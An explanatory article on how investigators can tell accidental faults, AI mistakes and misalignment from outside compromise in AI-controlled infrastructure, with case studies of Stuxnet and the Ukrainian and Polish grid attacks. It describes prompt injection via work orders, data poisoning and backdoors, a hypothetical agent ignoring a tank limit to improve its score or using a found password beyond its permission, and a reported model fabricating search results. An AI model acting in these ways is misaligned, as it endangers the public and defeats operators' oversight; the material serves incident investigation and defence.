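# Telling accidental misbehavior from adversarial compromise in AI that controls critical infrastructure

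## Faults, intrusions and misaligned AI in industrial control

Power grids, waterworks and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Unlike office computing, OT senses or changes the physical world, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Over the past decade, some operators have given AI systems a part in controlling this equipment. When such a system does something harmful, investigators must ask whether it went wrong by itself or someone made it go wrong.

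Attributing an incident means finding who or what caused it, and the right response depends on that finding. If a utility replaces a sensor when the cause was an intruder with a working password, the intruder still has access. Changing every password likewise does nothing about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. Plant engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI, since a broken valve, a careless operator and a saboteur can all cause the same flood. With AI, a system can also do harm when no part is broken and no outsider has interfered, either because it misunderstood what people wanted or because it understood and acted against it anyway.

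### A pump and a tank

Suppose a pump fills a tank that supplies a small town with water. A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small computer built for harsh environments. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the level it should maintain. If the tank is 4 meters deep and the setpoint is 3 meters, the controller switches the pump on when the level drops well below 3 meters and off when it reaches 3 meters. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical process. Pumping changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop.

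A controller is any device, program, AI system or person that reads the state of a process and sends it commands. A PLC is one example, and an operator who watches a gauge and works the pump by hand is another.

The operator normally monitors the loop on a screen that shows the water level and the state of the pump and allows manual control. A data log stores readings and commands with their times. In a simple installation, the screen and the log both take the level from the same sensor that feeds the controller, so a wrong reading appears in all three places. After a flood, the log shows what the sensor sent and what the controller ordered, but investigators need other evidence, such as a second gauge or a wet floor, to tell how high the water actually was.

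For this reason, dangerous processes also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process passes its limits. On the tank, it might be a second level switch at 3.7 meters, with its own wiring and small controller, that cuts power to the pump. The separation matters because it should keep a false reading in the main loop from reaching the safety system.

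Larger sites contain many such loops. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), lecture notes on the NIST handbook, distinguish distributed control systems (DCS), which run process plants, from supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which oversee equipment spread over a wide area. The notes also rank availability first among OT's usual priorities, above confidentiality. That ranking makes investigation harder, because staff will often want a town's water pump running again before anyone has copied the controller's memory.

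### From advice to direct control

An AI system in the control loop can advise the operator, choose setpoints or issue commands itself. As an adviser, it might read the tank level, the weather and the price of power, and suggest filling the tank before the evening. If it chooses setpoints, it might raise the target level to 3.2 meters ahead of a hot day while the PLC continues to switch the pump. These arrangements differ in what can stop an error from affecting the water. An operator can refuse bad advice, and a PLC can reject a setpoint above a fixed maximum. If the AI switches the pump directly, the only remaining safeguards are the limits that engineers have placed around it and the safety system.

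*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers. Operators applied the settings by hand, but found this too laborious and asked whether they could get the energy savings without the work. By August 2018, the AI controlled cooling directly in several data centers. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and picked the best combination that satisfied its safety constraints.

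Google put eight safeguards around the AI. The AI discarded any action for which its estimated confidence was low. It checked the rest against limits the operators had written, and the building's control system then checked them again against its own limits. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to ordinary rule-based automation at any time. Google also held the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings, though they still averaged about 30 percent.

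These eight safeguards cover the AI's actions and the handover when something goes wrong. None of them checks whether the sensor readings behind an action are accurate, though the local system may have done so by conventional means. If the same false reading reaches both layers of checking, a command that is wrong for the real building can pass both.

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system works two valves to hold the liquid level in a distillation column that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed at this, partly because the weather disturbed the process, so operators had set the valves by hand. The AI learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from the company that supplied the system, says the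 AI first trained on a simulator, then proposed valve settings that operators typed in themselves, and only then controlled the real column, for 35 days in January and February 2022. ENEOS Materials, the plant's owner, formally adopted the system in March 2023, and Yokogawa (2023) called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

The AI at Yokkaichi works within 5 percent of the target level. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and operators can stop the AI and return to the DCS. During the 35 days, some operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they should do so, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to the plant, nothing was wrong. Google's staff were similarly surprised when their system used winter weather to produce colder water than normal. An AI controller that works well will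 sometimes issue commands that no experienced person would, so a strange command is equally weak evidence of a malfunction and of an attack.

The same supplier has since moved to a larger site, the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there, a stage of natural gas processing. The rollout went in three phases, again starting with a simulator, and Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. According to Yokogawa's own early results, from an evaluation that was still under way, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and needed far less manual intervention.

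Grid operators have kept AI further from direct control. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90 percent of the Texas electric load, lists two machine-learning tools in use. They forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The review lists language models that recommend emergency measures to operators, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, only as a potential use. ERCOT called adoption slow, partly because it is hard to see how the models reach their results.

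Since August 2025, AI has been moving toward the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and to support operators in real time. But the uses that *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found at utilities in October 2026 were demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody could audit, were holding back broader use.

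Direct AI control probably remains the exception in late 2026, and the best-documented cases are narrow optimizers inside hard limits. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that manufacturers, grids and data centers are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, but attributes the deployments to "early adopters". Some of these early adopters are exploring AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battery, solar and wind farms and for mines. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and doesn't say how many deployments there are.

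### Seven ways to overfill a tank

Suppose an AI agent built on a language model runs the town's pump. It reads the water level, the weather forecast and the staff's work orders, and switches the pump on and off. One night the pump runs far past the 3-meter mark and stops only when the safety system cuts its power.

The cause may be a fault, meaning an unintended failure of equipment, software or configuration. For example, the sensor's float may have jammed at 2.4 meters. The agent then receives a reading that never rises and keeps the pump on, which would be correct if the reading were true.

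The sensor may also be working and the agent at fault. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate harmful actions by AI models, distinguishes two such cases, using terms from Shah and colleagues. A harmful action is a mistake if the AI system did not know that it was doing harm. It is misalignment if the system knew that the action went against what its users or developers intended and proceeded anyway. For example, an agent asked to keep the town supplied through a hot weekend makes a mistake if it takes this to mean that the tank should be as full as possible. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can get the same misunderstanding from its reward function. If the function penalizes a low tank but not an overfull one, the controller will learn to overfill. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the Yokkaichi algorithm with Yokogawa,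 called the design of the reward function the key to the whole method.

A misaligned agent, by contrast, would have read the 3-meter limit and understood that the staff mean it, but would run the pump past it because a fuller tank improves the supply statistics on which it is scored. This sense of misalignment requires that the agent knew what its owners wanted, which suits an agent that writes out its reasoning in sentences. It is hard to say what such knowledge would consist of for the valve controller at Yokkaichi, and the essay concedes that coherent, human-like motives may be the wrong model for some AI behavior in general. Misalignment in this strict sense therefore hardly applies to the industrial controllers with the longest record, though it is a real possibility for the agents that Lee describes.

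Accidental misbehavior is harmful behavior that no outside party caused, whether it comes from a fault, a mistake or misalignment. The term applies even when an agent breaks a limit on purpose.

Compromise is an outside party's unauthorized change to a system's inputs, instructions, code, model or commands. It can reach the pump by at least four routes:

- **A forged reading.** An outsider replaces the sensor's true value with 2.4 meters, and the agent responds as it did to the jammed float.
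- **An injected instruction.** A work order contains a hidden line to keep the pump on, and the agent obeys it. This is prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows. The outsider may never have entered the utility's network and may only have sent it a document.
- **A poisoned model.** Someone tampered with the training data so that the trained model would behave as the tamperer wanted, which is data poisoning. The result can be a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The tampering may predate the pump's installation and may have happened at another company.
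- **A stolen password.** An outsider logs in as an operator and turns the pump on. This is an intrusion, meaning unauthorized entry into a system or network, and the AI agent had no part in the harm.

These seven cases produce only about three distinct patterns in the data log. The jammed float and the forged reading both leave a level stuck at 2.4 meters and a pump that is on. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the float or find a gauge outside the control loop. The misunderstood goal, the ignored limit, the hidden line and the backdoor all leave a correct reading above 3 meters and an agent that kept pumping. Telling these four apart requires a record of what the agent read that night and how it reasoned, which an ordinary log of levels and commands doesn't contain. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or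 why. The stolen password looks like a decision by a member of staff.

### When the causes mix

A real incident can have more than one cause. An injected instruction works only because the model treats a line in a document as an order, and that weakness existed before anyone exploited it. The overfilled tank would count as a compromise, since an outsider changed the agent's instructions, but if the utility only deletes the work order, the agent will still obey the next one. If the agent already wrongly treats a fuller tank as always safer, an outsider who has noticed this can get it to overfill the tank just by sending a false heat warning. An investigator who stopped after finding either the agent's error or the forged warning would write an accurate but incomplete report.

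Training an AI to resist attacks can also cause harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.5. Testers planted fake defamatory material about the company among the model's web search results, and the model made up search results of its own, which looked like deception. Further investigation found that the model had taken the situation for a prompt injection and had learned to ignore such material in training meant to protect it from attack. An agent at a waterworks with the same habit could discard a genuine emergency order as a forgery. Even though no attacker was involved, an investigator would need to consider the agent's training against attacks to explain its behavior.

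Ordinary errors also make deliberate ones harder to spot, because when bad data are common and go unnoticed for long periods, a forged value can pass for another mistake. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data from various sources, and noted that some problems could go undetected for more than six months under the rule-based checks it was then using. ERCOT treats these as data errors, and nothing in its account points to tampering.

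The right label can depend on whose incident it is. Suppose a factory's AI agent, ordered to secure the factory's water supply, finds a utility password in an old email, logs in and runs the town's pump. For the utility, this is an intrusion and a compromise by an outside party. Nobody broke into the factory's systems, so the factory has to determine whether its own agent was misaligned or mistook having the password for permission to use it. The utility might be able to reconstruct the entry fully from its own records but not explain why it happened, because the agent's instructions and reasoning are stored on the factory's computers.

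### The public record

Gamble and Gao report no incident in which an AI controller in live infrastructure proved misaligned or was compromised by an outsider. Yokogawa reports none either, and states that no problems occurred during the year-long trial at Yokkaichi. Lee, who argues that the use of AI in the control loop is outpacing security, also cites no such case.

This is weak evidence that none has happened, because suppliers and owners wrote the accounts of the deployments. Lee also says many industrial sites cannot tell afterwards whether they had a cyberattack, a malfunction or an operator error, because they monitor their office networks but not their OT. Lee has a commercial interest in this claim as a seller of OT monitoring, but it fits what Wilden heard about utilities. At such a site, a misaligned AI controller could have caused a failure that was recorded as a pump fault.

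Attackers already use AI against infrastructure. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) relays Dragos's account of an intruder who broke into the office systems of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to explore the network and identify an industrial gateway and a platform for managing control equipment. The target was not an AI controller. Lee adds that several hostile groups have begun to map control loops in detail, copying configuration files and alarm data to learn how the physical processes work. In December 2025, one of these groups attacked small-scale power sources in Poland, including the management systems for renewable energy that operators now want AI to optimize.

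There is no documented case of a misaligned or compromised AI controller, so evidence on telling the two apart has to come from neighboring fields. Conventional plants have a long record of sabotage and breakdown, but their controllers could not misunderstand or disobey an order. AI agents have misbehaved in offices, laboratories and software companies, where they were not controlling industrial processes. Both kinds of evidence apply only by analogy to an AI system that runs a pump.

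## Stuxnet: sabotage that looked like failing equipment

Engineers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, expected their centrifuges to break. The rotors spun at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, and the plant's IR-1 model was an obsolete European design that Iran never managed to operate reliably. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put ordinary losses at up to 10 percent a year. Around the turn of 2010, the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within a few months. Stuxnet, malware written to damage those centrifuges while the control system reported normal operation, had existed for at least two years by then.

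### Grey dots

Iran had built the plant to keep running when centrifuges broke down, as Langner (2013) describes in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the malware and the plant. The centrifuges stood in groups of 164, called cascades, and each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three valves. When one began to shake, a protection system closed its valves and cut it off from the others, which kept running while staff replaced it. Its dot on the control screen turned from green to grey. Official press photographs from a presidential visit in 2008 show a screen with two grey dots, which nobody seems to have thought worth hiding. A grey dot caused by sabotage would have looked the same as any other.

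The IAEA's quarterly reports outline what went wrong in module A26, a block of 18 cascades. The number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to 10 in August and 6 in November. By late January 2010, at least 11 cascades had run into serious trouble, and inspectors found their centrifuges disconnected. Albright and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, objected that the obvious explanations, bad parts and careless assembly, did not account for why the centrifuges had run for so long before failing.

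This account of what the plant's engineers saw is Langner's reconstruction, based on the malware's code and on control-room footage that Iranian television had broadcast. No testimony from the engineers supports it.

### Why the readings stayed normal

Stuxnet contained two attacks, each hidden in a different way. The older one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by taking over the controllers of their protection system. The malware sat between the controller's own program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. Before an attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then closed valves so that gas could enter a cascade but not leave, and fed the recording to the controller's program in a loop.

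The operators' screens and the alarm software received the same recording. The controller's legitimate program kept running, but it was responding to readings from before the attack, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Automatic protection failed because the same controllers read the sensors, checked for danger and operated the valves.

Small pressure controllers formed another layer of protection and should have opened a relief valve in each part of the cascade. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed their calibration so that they registered any pressure as normal. They were separate devices, but the main controller could alter their settings.

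The later attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It commanded the centrifuges to spin about a third faster for 15 minutes and, about a month later, to slow almost to a stop and speed back up over 50 minutes. Langner, whose team found the replay code, says that only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings, though many accounts say the speed attack did too. The speed attack just suspended the controller's normal program, which was supposed to keep updating the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its numbers from there would have shown the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right. The jammed float in the water tank also produces a frozen reading.

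The protection system still worked during the speed attack. It would have isolated each centrifuge that cracked, and Symantec, the antivirus company that analyzed the malware, told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code to block the emergency release of gas. The malware did turn off the warnings built into the frequency converters, which set the motors' speed. The protection system could limit the damage, but it gave the staff no reason to suspect anything except bad centrifuges.

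### Discovery outside the plant

The first trace of the project dates from November 2005, when someone registered internet addresses that the malware would later contact. In November 2007, someone uploaded a copy to a public virus-scanning service. No antivirus company understood what it was until years later, when Symantec recognized it from later versions and published *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013).

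New versions followed in June 2009 and in March and April 2010. According to the February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, they first infected five organizations with a presence in Iran, in one case about 12 hours after the attackers finished building the program. The older version had spread only through project files for Siemens controllers. The new ones copied themselves between Windows computers, using flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and some carried stolen digital certificates. These changes made them much easier to notice. On June 17, 2010, VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran.

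Stuxnet came to light through its behavior on ordinary Windows computers, not through anything that happened to the centrifuges. Analysts then had to work backward to the target. On nearly all the computers it reached, Stuxnet did no physical harm. Symantec found that the attack on motor speeds required one model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The malware also monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running in a certain speed range. These checks ruled out almost every factory in the world but did not identify Natanz. Even the February 2011 edition of Symantec's report described the target as "such as a gas pipeline or power plant".

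Centrifuge experts could narrow down the target further. After slowing the motors, the malware returned them to 1,064 hertz (cycles per second). An official from a government that followed Iran's program closely had told the institute in 2008 that this was the nominal frequency of the IR-1 centrifuge. The highest frequency in the code was 1,410 hertz, and Albright and colleagues calculated that an IR-1 rotor flies apart somewhere between 1,400 and 1,432 hertz. However, they could not confirm that Natanz used either make of converter, and the IAEA did not know whether it did.

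Analysis of the older version of Stuxnet later removed most of the remaining doubt that Natanz was the target. McDonald and colleagues found that this version searched for equipment labels with module numbers from A21 to A28, a range that includes the known Natanz modules A24, A26 and A28. It was also written for cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, the layout at Natanz.

### Evidence of intent

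The narrow targeting is strong evidence of sabotage, because no ordinary programming error makes software check for one plant's layout before it acts. The concealment is at least as strong evidence. Stuxnet altered the controller's program and filtered the changes out of what an engineer would see when inspecting it from an infected computer. A frozen speed reading proves little by itself, since a crashed program can also leave one, but recording 21 seconds of good readings and playing them back while the valves close is hard to explain innocently.

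Langner points out that the pressure attack could have turned the gas solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that the code monitored the pressure closely and stopped before that point. Such sudden destruction would have prompted an investigation that found the cause fairly easily, whereas a steady loss of rotors looked like poor reliability. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. By the end of 2010, his consultancy, the Langner Group, considered the malware's purpose "beyond reasonable doubt" and noted that a full analysis was possible without going near the controllers at Natanz.

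The breakages alone did not show that the cause was sabotage. In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the pressure attack might destroy up to about 18 percent of the centrifuges in a cascade. Up to 20 percent had crashed in the plant's first phase of operation, far more than the Iranians expected. But the institute added that "incompetent operations" could have produced the same figure.

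The public evidence therefore doesn't prove that Stuxnet put the centrifuges out of service. The code shows what the attackers intended, and the inspection reports show that centrifuges went out of service, but only timing and a good technical fit connect the two. In December 2010, after Symantec's analysis was public, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a report for the US Congress, still said that the actual target, "if any, is unknown".

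### Disputes over damage and responsibility

The figure of 1,000 lost centrifuges is a count of removals. Albright and colleagues inferred from IAEA data that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and from the replacement that they had broken. The first inference has good support. UN officials watched through surveillance cameras as Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, according to a *Washington Post* story excerpted in the news digest Daily Alert. The cameras could not show what was wrong with the machines.

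The loss of 1,000 centrifuges could also have had a cause other than sabotage. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and at a 10 percent failure rate it would lose about 870 in an ordinary year. Losing more than that in a few months was abnormal, but a bad batch of parts could have caused it. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" and listed open questions. Two months later the institute was more confident. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), it believed that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and called the effect "significant".

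Barzashka (2013) disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judging the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Barzashka thought the malware might even have helped Iran on balance, one reason being that it revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, as Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) relays. The production figures also give the skeptics some support. Output of enriched uranium rose in the same quarter that the cascades in A26 came out of service, and Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank.

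Rising output doesn't rule out heavy breakage, though. Iran kept a stock of spare centrifuges at least half as large as the number in operation, and the plant was still producing far less than its design allowed. Langner, who put the setback at two years, concedes that the actual outcome is unclear because no information exists on how many controllers the malware infected.

On November 23, 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that vigilance had kept the virus from harming any equipment. Within a week President Ahmadinejad contradicted him, saying that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ahmadinejad had no obvious reason to invent such damage, so Stuxnet, or something like it, probably did break some centrifuges, though the figure of 1,000 remains a guess.

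Many people believe that the United States and Israel wrote Stuxnet, and Langner cites *New York Times* reporting from 2012 in which senior US officials discussed the secret operation, allegedly code-named Olympic Games. The code offers weaker evidence of who wrote it. McDonald and colleagues saw enough difference between the early and late versions to suspect separate groups of developers, but that doesn't identify a country. Knowing who was responsible mattered less to the engineers at Natanz than to diplomats, because the engineers could have cleaned the controllers without knowing who had infected them. They couldn't have done so while they believed that the problem was bad rotors.

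### Measuring from outside the controller

If an engineer at Natanz had suspected a controller during the pressure attack and checked it, the pressure readings would have looked normal, and so would the controller's program when viewed from an infected computer. Neither result would have been a reason to trust the controller, because a well-compromised controller also produces normal readings. Sufficiently odd data from a suspect controller can be evidence of compromise, but to rule compromise out, the engineer would have needed a measurement that the controller could not alter.

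The simplest source of evidence was sound. Langner argues that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 or more rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. The rotors may have slowed less than the commands suggest, since Albright and colleagues calculated that they might have lost less than a fifth of their speed before the 50 minutes ran out. The uranium accounts were another source. The plant should have used about 10 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, but for most of 2007 it used more. The excess could have been gas escaping into the waste system because of the valve attack, but the institute noted that the plant had enough ordinary operating problems to account for much of it.

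The sound of the centrifuges and the uranium accounts could at most have shown that the plant was not doing what the screens indicated. A broken sensor could cause the same mismatch, so finding the cause required inspecting the controller through a route the malware did not control. Symantec notes that an engineer can recognize an infected controller by examining its program from a clean computer. The infection would also have been visible in network traffic if the plant used the Siemens monitoring software that Stuxnet infected, because every five seconds that software requested data from the controllers that no legitimate program had put there. Langner thinks a careful analyst would have noticed these requests within hours.

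A second instrument is useful only if the suspect controller cannot change its settings. At Natanz, the compromised controller probably did change the settings of the small pressure controllers. Similarly, whoever has compromised an AI agent may be able to falsify the agent's own log of what it read and did.

The same problem exists where there is no controller. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) describes an older sabotage program that the security company SentinelOne discovered and that, according to SecurityWeek, attackers used in 2005. Fast16 silently altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations. Schneier thinks that it was probably American and that it was used against Iran. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) also reports that it was probably meant to slow that program. Fast16 spread across networks by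 itself, so an engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on a colleague's computer could have got the same wrong answer.

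## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

*Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* (Tomlinson) lists three confirmed power cuts caused by Russian hackers in Ukraine, in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. The hackers attempted another in April 2022. In 2015, the operators watched the attack happen, whereas Stuxnet had hidden its sabotage behind normal readings. In the later attacks, the proof came mostly from software and logs, often long after power was restored.

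### December 2015: intruders at the controls

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, operators at three regional electricity companies saw the cursors on their screens begin to move by themselves. Intruders had taken over the control software and were opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect a line to the rest of the grid, at one substation after another. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff who could only watch, because the intruders had logged them out of their workstations and changed the passwords.

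About 225,000 customers lost power. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the account of a US government team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, told customers it had lost 30 substations and that 80,000 homes and businesses were without power.

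The companies restored power by sending crews to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by SANS, a security training institute. The crews worked without the control computers, which still contained malware. Sobczak and Behr report that the companies then operated manually for months because they could not trust their networks.

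The companies believed that the intruders had logged in with real staff passwords. A log of commands would therefore have looked much like a record of operators opening their own breakers, as with the stolen password at the water tank. The attack was obvious within minutes only because someone at the screen knew they had not touched the mouse.

### What ruled out a fault

People farther away took longer to convince. The SANS analysts were privately skeptical at first, as they later wrote in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center. They explained that industrial companies often have reliability problems and wrongly blame them on malware that happens to be on the network. Malware had turned up in Ukraine, including KillDisk, which wipes computers. One theory was that the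 grid had failed by itself and KillDisk was unrelated, and another was that KillDisk had caused the blackout.

SANS rejected both. A distribution grid keeps delivering power when its control computers fail, and the institute's analyst had seen many such systems fail without an outage. Something has to open the breakers to cut the power, and KillDisk could not do that. The wiped computers were evidence that an attacker had been in the network, but they did not explain the outage.

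The attackers also disabled the converters that carry commands from the control room to substation equipment. They overwrote the converters' built-in software with a corrupted version, apparently the same one each time, at several sites within a short period. A botched update can also disable a converter, but a company is unlikely to send one to several substations by chance while its breakers are opening. At one or more of the companies, the attackers had also scheduled the backup power for the company's buildings or computers to switch off. One control center lost its backup supply at 6 p.m. and could not restart its system.

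Meanwhile, thousands of calls flooded a company's call center, so customers could not report the outage. The calls alone were weak evidence of an attack, because an accidental blackout also jams telephone lines. They became much stronger evidence once investigators traced them to Russia. The SANS analysts first thought the calls were meant to keep operators from learning how far the outage extended, but later thought they were more likely meant to frustrate customers.

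The US team concluded that the wiping, the corrupted converters and the loss of backup power were all meant to hinder the repairs. A single fault would not do all this, and separate faults would have had to hit three companies, with three different control systems, in the same half hour by coincidence.

The US team could not review the technical evidence independently and relied on interviews and documents. The SANS analysts saw malware samples and some logs from the control systems, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack and no logs from the substation devices. They still rated the claim of an attack as confirmed, the highest grade on their scale. That seems right, since there were eyewitnesses at the control desks and the malware matched their accounts. Ukraine's government blamed Russia almost at once, but the US government did not add its own attribution to the CISA account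 until July 2021.

### December 2016: commands from software

Shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, a substation near Kyiv lost power. It belonged to Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage transmission network. The city lost about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of its consumption, according to another of LMU's OT Security Notes (2026). Ukrenergo's staff switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), then an analyst at Dragos. The outage lasted about an hour.

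Ukrenergo issued a statement the next day, but news outlets did not report that a cyberattack had caused the outage until January 11, 2017, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in an online reference on cyber law. The malware became public only that June, when the Slovak antivirus company ESET described it under the name Industroyer. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report from the same month, confirmed that the attackers had used it in Kyiv.

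In 2015, people operated the breakers by remote control. In 2016, a program did much of this by sending commands in the protocols, or message formats, that grid equipment obeys. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), Slowik's paper on the malware, this was the first attack on a grid in which malware carried out the final disruptive step semi-autonomously. The operators presumably saw no moving cursor, only breakers opening without an order from the control room, which a faulty controller could also cause. That doubt remained until someone found the malware and worked out what it did, since software written to switch off substations has no innocent reason to be in a grid company's network. The early reports also left open how the attackers had entered the control network, which Slowik later reconstructed from logs and other forensic evidence.

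### A trap for the people restoring power

Industroyer's direct effects were modest for such an elaborate tool, and Slowik came to think that the blackout was only meant to be the first step. His argument depends on protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on a line and open the breaker when they leave the safe range, for example when a short circuit sends too much current through a transformer. Without this protection, the transformer can burn out.

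In a later paper for Dragos, Slowik set out what the attackers probably intended. The malware would open the breakers and cut the power. It would then wipe files that the control computers needed, so operators could no longer monitor or control the substation remotely. Finally, it would disable the protective relays. Working in a hurry and without a full view of the substation, the operators would close the breakers by hand, as their colleagues had done a year earlier. Current would then return to unprotected equipment, and an overload could destroy it.

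The evidence for the last part of the attack is the malware. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers who first analyzed it found a tool for exploiting a known flaw in a type of Siemens protective relay. Disabling a relay doesn't cut the power, so this tool would add little to a plan for a short blackout. It makes much more sense if the attackers expected the power to come back. Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* reports that Slowik also relied on the order in which the attackers used their tools, which suggested that they wanted to do "more than turn the lights off for a few hours".

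However, the attack on the relays failed, so nobody has seen what it would have done. The attackers may have wanted only to give the repair crews one more broken device to deal with, as they had with the converters in 2015. Even with the relays disabled, closing a breaker causes damage only if an overload or a short circuit follows, and Slowik writes of "possible physical destruction" in his summary. It is well established that the attackers tried to disable the relays, and the best available explanation is that they wanted to wreck the substation. But that explanation is inferred from code and timing, and nobody knows whether the plan could have worked.

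### 2022: attacks in wartime

In April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to black out part of Ukraine with a new version of Industroyer. Their target was a regional energy provider, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory. In advisories issued at the time and relayed by Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine*, Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and said it had gone after high-voltage substations. The malware's purpose was clear, and because no blackout was confirmed, investigators did not have to establish the cause of one.

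On October 10, 2022, a Ukrainian city lost power for less than a day. Russian missiles hit infrastructure across the country that same day. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues at Mandiant, the security company that responded to the incident, concluded in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) that Sandworm had "likely" tripped the breakers by misusing the victim's own control system. The intruders had been in the network since June or earlier.

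An engineer whose substation went dead that day could easily have blamed the missile strikes, and few other signs pointed to an intruder. Proska and colleagues found fewer accompanying acts than in the 2015 and 2016 attacks. Two days after the outage, the attackers ran a wiper to limit the investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*. This may have had the opposite effect, because although a wiper can destroy the record of what attackers did, missile strikes could not explain its presence.

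The public did not learn of this attack until November 2023. Mandiant did not name the victim, and it is not publicly known how many customers were affected or how staff restored their power. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought the purpose was psychological, according to SC Media. If so, it is odd that the attackers chose a day when people would blame the outage on the missiles.

### Poland, December 2025

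On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, attackers in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers damaged the controllers that grid companies use to supervise the farms. The companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. SecurityWeek explains that most industrial devices carry on in their last state when communications fail. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped data-wiping malware that had already started on more than 100 machines.

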